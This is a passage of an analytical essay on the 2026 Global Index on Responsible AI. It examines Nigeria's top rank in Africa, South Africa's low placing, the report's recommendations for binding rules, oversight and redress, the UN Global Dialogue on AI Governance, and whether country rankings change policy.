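Nigeria would also still have ranked first in Africa even if researchers had documented a case of government misuse of AI there. They documented none, and a single case would have lowered its score only to 44.1, which would have placed it 40th in the world.

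The allAfrica story wrongly puts South Africa second in Africa, followed by Libya, Zambia, the Gambia and Mauritius. It leaves out nine countries that scored higher than South Africa, including Egypt and Kenya. These five rank between 77th and 84th in the world, so the reporter may have overlooked an earlier page of the table. *Nigeria becomes Africa's highest-ranked country for Responsible AI* (Eleanya, 2026) describes Nigeria as overtaking Egypt and Kenya. Nigeria does rank above both, but "overtaking" implies that it ranked below them in an earlier edition, and the index's method doesn't allow comparisons between editions.

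### How the rest of Africa did

Africa's average score of 21.79 is the lowest of any region, slightly below the Caribbean's 22.42. African scores range from Nigeria's 45.93 to South Sudan's 4.04, the lowest in the world.

The Global Center on AI Governance says in its press release that six of the 39 African countries score above the world average: Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya, Ghana, Benin and Morocco. Côte d'Ivoire should probably be a seventh, because its score of 35.18 is just above the world average of 35.01 that the published regional averages imply.

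Four of those seven countries are in West Africa, but half of the 12 West African countries in the Index score below 15. North Africa's average is higher, at about 27 compared with West Africa's 25. Scores vary widely within West Africa. Benin, Nigeria's neighbour to the west, scores 37, while Niger, to the north, scores 12.

African governments have adopted no framework of any kind in 79.5% of possible cases. Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) describes these cases as lacking a legal framework, which understates the lack of binding rules. Most existing frameworks have no legal force, so binding rules are missing in about 95% of possible cases.

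Coming first in Africa is therefore easier than coming first in Europe, where Nigeria's score would put it 25th of 32 countries. Nigeria's policy score is still higher than those of Japan, Canada and Switzerland, which rank above it overall because their general conditions are much better.

### Why is South Africa only 77th?

South Africa has the highest score in Africa for CSO Engagement and the second highest for Enabling Conditions, after Mauritius. But it ranks only 15th on the continent for AI Policy, with a score of 10.8, compared with 32 for Libya, where two rival governments compete for power.

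One likely reason Nigeria came first is that South Africa had not adopted a final AI policy before the survey closed. The South African government had published a national AI policy framework for comment in August 2024, but a draft earns far fewer points than an adopted strategy, even if the strategy has no legal force.

How researchers classified existing laws may also have affected the scores. South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, as Nigeria's Act does. Under the Center's formula, a perfect law with no initiatives adds between 3.6 and 4.8 points to a country's AI Policy score for each subject it covers. Such a law would therefore earn South Africa's whole score by covering two or three subjects. Anyone could use the Center's published data to check whether researchers treated the two laws alike.

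South Africa's interval of 48 to 79 is one of the widest in the Index. With equal weights for the three pillars, it would rank about 49th, because its active civil society and stronger institutions would count for more. Under the present weights, it would tie with Nigeria if its AI Policy score rose to 38, about the same as Kenya's. A single non-binding strategy covering about nine new subjects might be enough to raise the score that far, even before the government began to carry it out.

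The Center has its headquarters in South Africa, so the low rank is at least a sign that it didn't favour its own country.

### What is 38th place worth?

Whitehead (2026) points out in *Nigeria Tops Africa on Responsible AI Governance Index* that leading in AI governance is not the same as deploying AI. No indicator in the index measures how many Nigerian companies, hospitals or farmers use AI, and a country could have excellent rules but very little AI. An investor who wants to know where the technology is spreading would learn more from an index of AI readiness or adoption.

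A more serious problem is that the rank is a weak measure of how well people are protected. The Index does not assess the effects of AI policies, although Media Rights Agenda reports that it measures whether they work.

Suppose a lender's software wrongly rejects one applicant in Lagos and another in Johannesburg. Both countries have a law on automated decisions, but the applicants' chances of a remedy depend on whether they learn that software was involved, whether the regulator can examine it, and how long a court would take. South Africa has better general conditions, so the applicant in Johannesburg may have a better chance even though the country ranks much lower.

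Nigeria's result still has value. Its government has written more rules and started more programmes than many richer governments have. Governments can take these steps more quickly than they can speed up courts or make phones cheaper. Nigeria's rules cover more than 200 million people, the largest population of any African country. Its data protection law gives them some enforceable rights in relation to AI, which few African countries offer.

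Nigerian campaigners can also use the result. The government welcomed the overall rank, so it will find it harder to dismiss the score of 23.65 for its own use of AI. Full marks for disclosing government algorithms would add 4 points to Nigeria's total and, if other countries' scores stayed the same, move it up to 35th. To earn them, the government would need a strong binding rule and three initiatives, such as a public register of the AI systems that ministries use.

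## What does the report ask governments to do, and can an index bring it about?

The last of the 2026 report's ten findings is that AI governance is fragmenting before countries have agreed on any minimum protection. Adams and colleagues count 73 of 135 countries (54%) with a national AI policy or an equivalent. Civil society organisations (CSOs) have a working way to take part in governing AI, such as seats on an advisory body, in 36 countries according to the executive summary and 40 according to the detailed finding.

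Governments consulted civil society organizations while writing 37 of the national policies, but only 25 policies give them a continuing role.

Countries also differ in what they choose to govern. Only two subjects, transparency and technical safety, have roughly the same priority in every region. Adams and colleagues take this to mean that governments agree more easily on procedures than on whom the rules should protect.

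Their main worry is *interoperability*, or making countries' rules and standards compatible so that AI products can cross borders easily. If governments do this first, a company could sell its hiring software in a second country while applicants there still have no right to contest a rejection.

Adams and colleagues accept that differences between countries aren't bad in themselves. Governments can learn from each other's mistakes, and the same weak rules everywhere would be worse than a mix of weak and strong ones. Adams and colleagues' argument depends instead on the lack of a minimum standard across countries.

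Adams and colleagues set out ten priorities to provide that minimum, most of which fall under five demands: binding rules, independent oversight, redress, public registers, and cooperation among countries in the Global South. In a press release carried by African Wireless Communications (2026), Rachel Adams says governments need the first four. Adams and colleagues don't set deadlines for the priorities or estimate their costs.

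### Binding rules and bodies to enforce them

Binding rules have to come from a parliament or, as in Peru, a ministry with the power to issue decrees. Adams and colleagues want such rules wherever harm is foreseeable and serious, and they name nine areas, from children's rights to the environment. These areas cover more than half of the Index's policy subjects, so the list does little to help a parliament with time for only one AI law choose its subject. Sexual deepfakes would rank well ahead of linguistic diversity if judged by how foreseeable and serious the harm is. Linguistic diversity is on the full list but not in the executive summary's version.

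A law costs a government little to write, but companies bear much of the cost of following it. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000, or roughly 4%, to the cost of an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, not counting any outside checks. A small country could spare companies some of this cost by accepting the tests they already do for the EU. But it would then be adopting another region's standards, which Adams and colleagues want countries in the Global South to avoid.

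Fewer than 30 countries have an independent oversight body that helps carry out their AI frameworks. Creating one requires a law that gives it powers and a finance ministry willing to fund it every year. The European Commission expected each EU member state to need between one and 25 full-time staff to supervise the AI Act, depending on what it already had. For a poorer country, adding AI to the duties of an existing data protection regulator is probably the cheapest way to start, though the regulator would have to compete with technology companies for people who can test software.

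Adams and colleagues also want governments and funders to support regulators, universities and civil society organizations, so that expertise doesn't depend mainly on the companies that need regulating. This independence is hard to achieve even for the Global Center on AI Governance, whose work with Google includes building the capacity of African data protection authorities.

### Redress and public registers

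A welfare agency could offer redress without waiting for a new law, but it would need staff to explain decisions and reconsider them. An agency that automated its decisions to save money has little reason to offer redress voluntarily. An outside body, such as a court or ombudsman, must also be able to overrule the agency.

A register needs an order from the centre of government and work by every ministry. The effort is modest if ministries already know what they use. Canada's register lists 409 systems. If each entry took two working days, the list would take 818 working days, or about a year's work for four people.

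Governments may find it harder to identify their AI systems than to describe them. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?*, which draws on a survey of 60 economies, describes AI use in government as often informal and limited to individual tasks. A register of official systems would miss a civil servant who pastes a benefit claim into a public chatbot. Governments would also need rules on that kind of use, and occasional surveys to check whether staff follow them.

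### Cooperation in the Global South

Adams and colleagues argue that countries in the Global South should form common positions and then negotiate shared standards instead of importing them. This is mainly a job for foreign and technology ministries. It costs little beyond staff and travel, but governments have to agree on what they want.

The Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network is already a small version of this. It brings together officials from Ghana, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa and Uganda, and the Center is its secretariat. Common clauses for government contracts would be a practical first step for such a group, because a supplier may find it harder to refuse a request for test results from seven ministries than from one.

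But countries can take a common position that isn't about rights, as the main bloc of developing countries did at the UN's first meeting on AI governance.

### What the UN Dialogue produced

Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. AI4D, the Index's main funding programme, reports that Adams and co-author Nicolás Grossman launched the second edition in Geneva that same week. If the reported release date of 8 July is right, the second edition came out the day after the Dialogue ended, too late for its debates.

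The delegates did hear a similar warning from a scientific panel. Its 40 independent experts presented a report that they had completed in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute.

The Dialogue produced no binding commitments. Its main result is an 18-page summary that the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, released on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's office for digital technologies, lists four points on which the co-chairs saw views converging:

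- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Countries remain unequal in computing power, data and skills.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The third point comes closest to what Adams and colleagues want, but a government can consider human rights without giving anyone a right to complain. None of the four points mentions public registers, oversight bodies or redress.

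Governments disagree even about the role of human rights in AI governance. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), three legal scholars report that the joint statement by China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did the statements by Japan and Türkiye. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law.

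This is awkward for Adams and colleagues, who want both a minimum based on rights and more influence for the South. Leaving a phrase out of a statement doesn't mean opposing it, and Uruguay shows that Southern governments don't all agree. But if they bargain as a bloc, they may well ask first for chips, data and training. The three scholars themselves think that access to AI, together with the capacity to govern it, is the subject on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments.

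Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, criticise the assumption that more access is always good, and ask who profits when a risky technology spreads. They also note that the Dialogue has no legal authority to enforce anything, that it largely ignored domestic surveillance and AI in war, and that the United States took little or no part in it. The lack of US participation limits what any agreement could achieve, because so many leading AI companies are American.

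The Dialogue did better on participation. Aneja and Gupta report that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. They add that nobody yet knows how much the UN will use these suggestions.

The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities before a UN review in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Protecting children looks like the best candidate for an early agreement. It is one of the points of convergence, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has already proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening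 US China divide* reports, although a pledge would still be voluntary.

### Did the first edition influence Colombia and Kenya?

With no global agreement in sight, the Index has to influence governments one at a time. AI4D says the first edition aimed to encourage them to strengthen their commitments. The Center said in its *Invitation to Collaborate* that the findings had informed national AI strategies "in countries like Colombia and Kenya".

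The timing is consistent with the Center's claim, since Colombia adopted its national AI policy in February 2025 and Kenya launched its strategy that March, both less than a year after the first edition. But the invitation doesn't cite a passage in either document, so the claim depends on the Center's own account. The Center also had a reason to stress its influence, because it was asking organisations in Europe and North America to collect data without pay.

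A citation in one of the strategies would show only that the drafters knew the Index. Better evidence would be an early draft that lacked some protection, a later one that included it, and an official who could explain the change. Even then, the change might not have come from the Index, because Kenyan officials belong to the policymaker network that the Center runs and could have picked up the same ideas in a meeting.

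In its annual report, the Center says that 97 independent sources cited its work, including the Index. These citations show that people read the work, but not that governments act on it.

The growth in frameworks between the two editions doesn't settle whether the index influences governments either, because ChatGPT, the EU's AI Act and UNESCO's work with governments also encouraged countries to adopt them. A researcher could compare countries in the first edition with similar ones that the Center left out because it couldn't find a suitable researcher. If the ranked countries adopted more rules afterwards, that would be some evidence that the index had an effect, though countries with AI policy researchers may be more likely to write AI rules anyway.

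### Do rankings change policy?

Other rankings have changed laws. In *Politics by Number* (2015), the political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons studied the US State Department's yearly report on human trafficking, which grades governments on their efforts to stop it. Countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, and if the State Department put them on its watch list.

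This is weaker support for the Index than it first appears, because the United States can withhold some aid from countries with the lowest grade, while a low score on the Index has no such consequence. And Kelley and Simmons measured whether countries passed a new criminal law, not whether trafficking fell. Their result makes it plausible that the Index could lead to more AI laws, but it is much weaker evidence that people would be safer.

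The World Bank's *Doing Business* index is a closer comparison because it too scored governments largely on their rules, ranking countries by how easy their regulations made it to start and run a company. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons found in *The Power of Ranking* (2019) that governments changed regulations in response, and that some reorganised parts of their bureaucracy to do so. India made a higher rank a national goal and rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years. The Bank measured only Delhi and Mumbai, so India could climb without changing much for businesses elsewhere.

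Rules on paper also turned out to be a poor guide to practice. In *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (2015), the economists Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett found that the time *Doing Business* said procedures such as getting a construction permit should legally take was a bad predictor of the time companies said they took. Where enforcement was weak, companies often made their own deals with officials.

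The World Bank's *Doing Business* index also became valuable enough to manipulate. Outside lawyers concluded in 2021 that Bank staff, under pressure from senior leaders, had changed data so that China ranked 78th in the 2018 edition instead of 85th. The Bank ended the index in September 2021.

Nothing suggests that anyone has altered the Center's data, which outsiders can check. The more relevant problem at the Bank is that it sold advice to governments that wanted to improve their rank, while also deciding what the rank would be. The Center also offers policy advice, and its annual report says that its staff have helped develop AI strategies. It could easily publish a list of the governments it has advised next to their scores.

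### Could governments just publish more documents?

A government could fairly easily raise its rank in the Index without protecting anyone, because a non-binding strategy earns most of the points available for having a framework on each subject it mentions. The government could then cite its rank as proof of success, as Nigeria's minister did.

The 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI, the second edition, says it pays closer attention to implementation than the first. In his foreword, Vilas Dhar writes that an index that only counted frameworks would have "ratified" the illusion that commitments amount to protection.

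The index's evidence is more likely than its ranking to push governments to act. The questions added for this edition identify strategies that have no budget and laws that nobody has begun to apply, and a journalist or opposition politician can use those findings. But these questions barely affect the score, so a minister who cares only about the rank still has little reason to set up a regulator.

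Adams and colleagues seem to see the limits of scores, and they built most of their report on simple counts because a statement such as "only 55 countries have a framework on children's rights" is easier to act on than an average score of 28. Campaigners can also use the counts to make more precise demands. For example, a Kenyan group can ask its government to become the first in Africa with rules on disclosing public-sector algorithms. That demand is harder to meet with a general strategy than a call for a better rank is.

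The World Bank drew a similar lesson from *Doing Business*. Its replacement, *Business Ready*, adds surveys of companies to experts' accounts of the law and publishes no overall ranking. For AI, the Center could have a few people in each country ask a ministry whether software had played a part in a decision about them, and record how many got a useful answer within a month. A government could raise its score on this measure only by answering people's questions. Testing this in 135 countries would be expensive, so the Center might have to start with 10 or 20.
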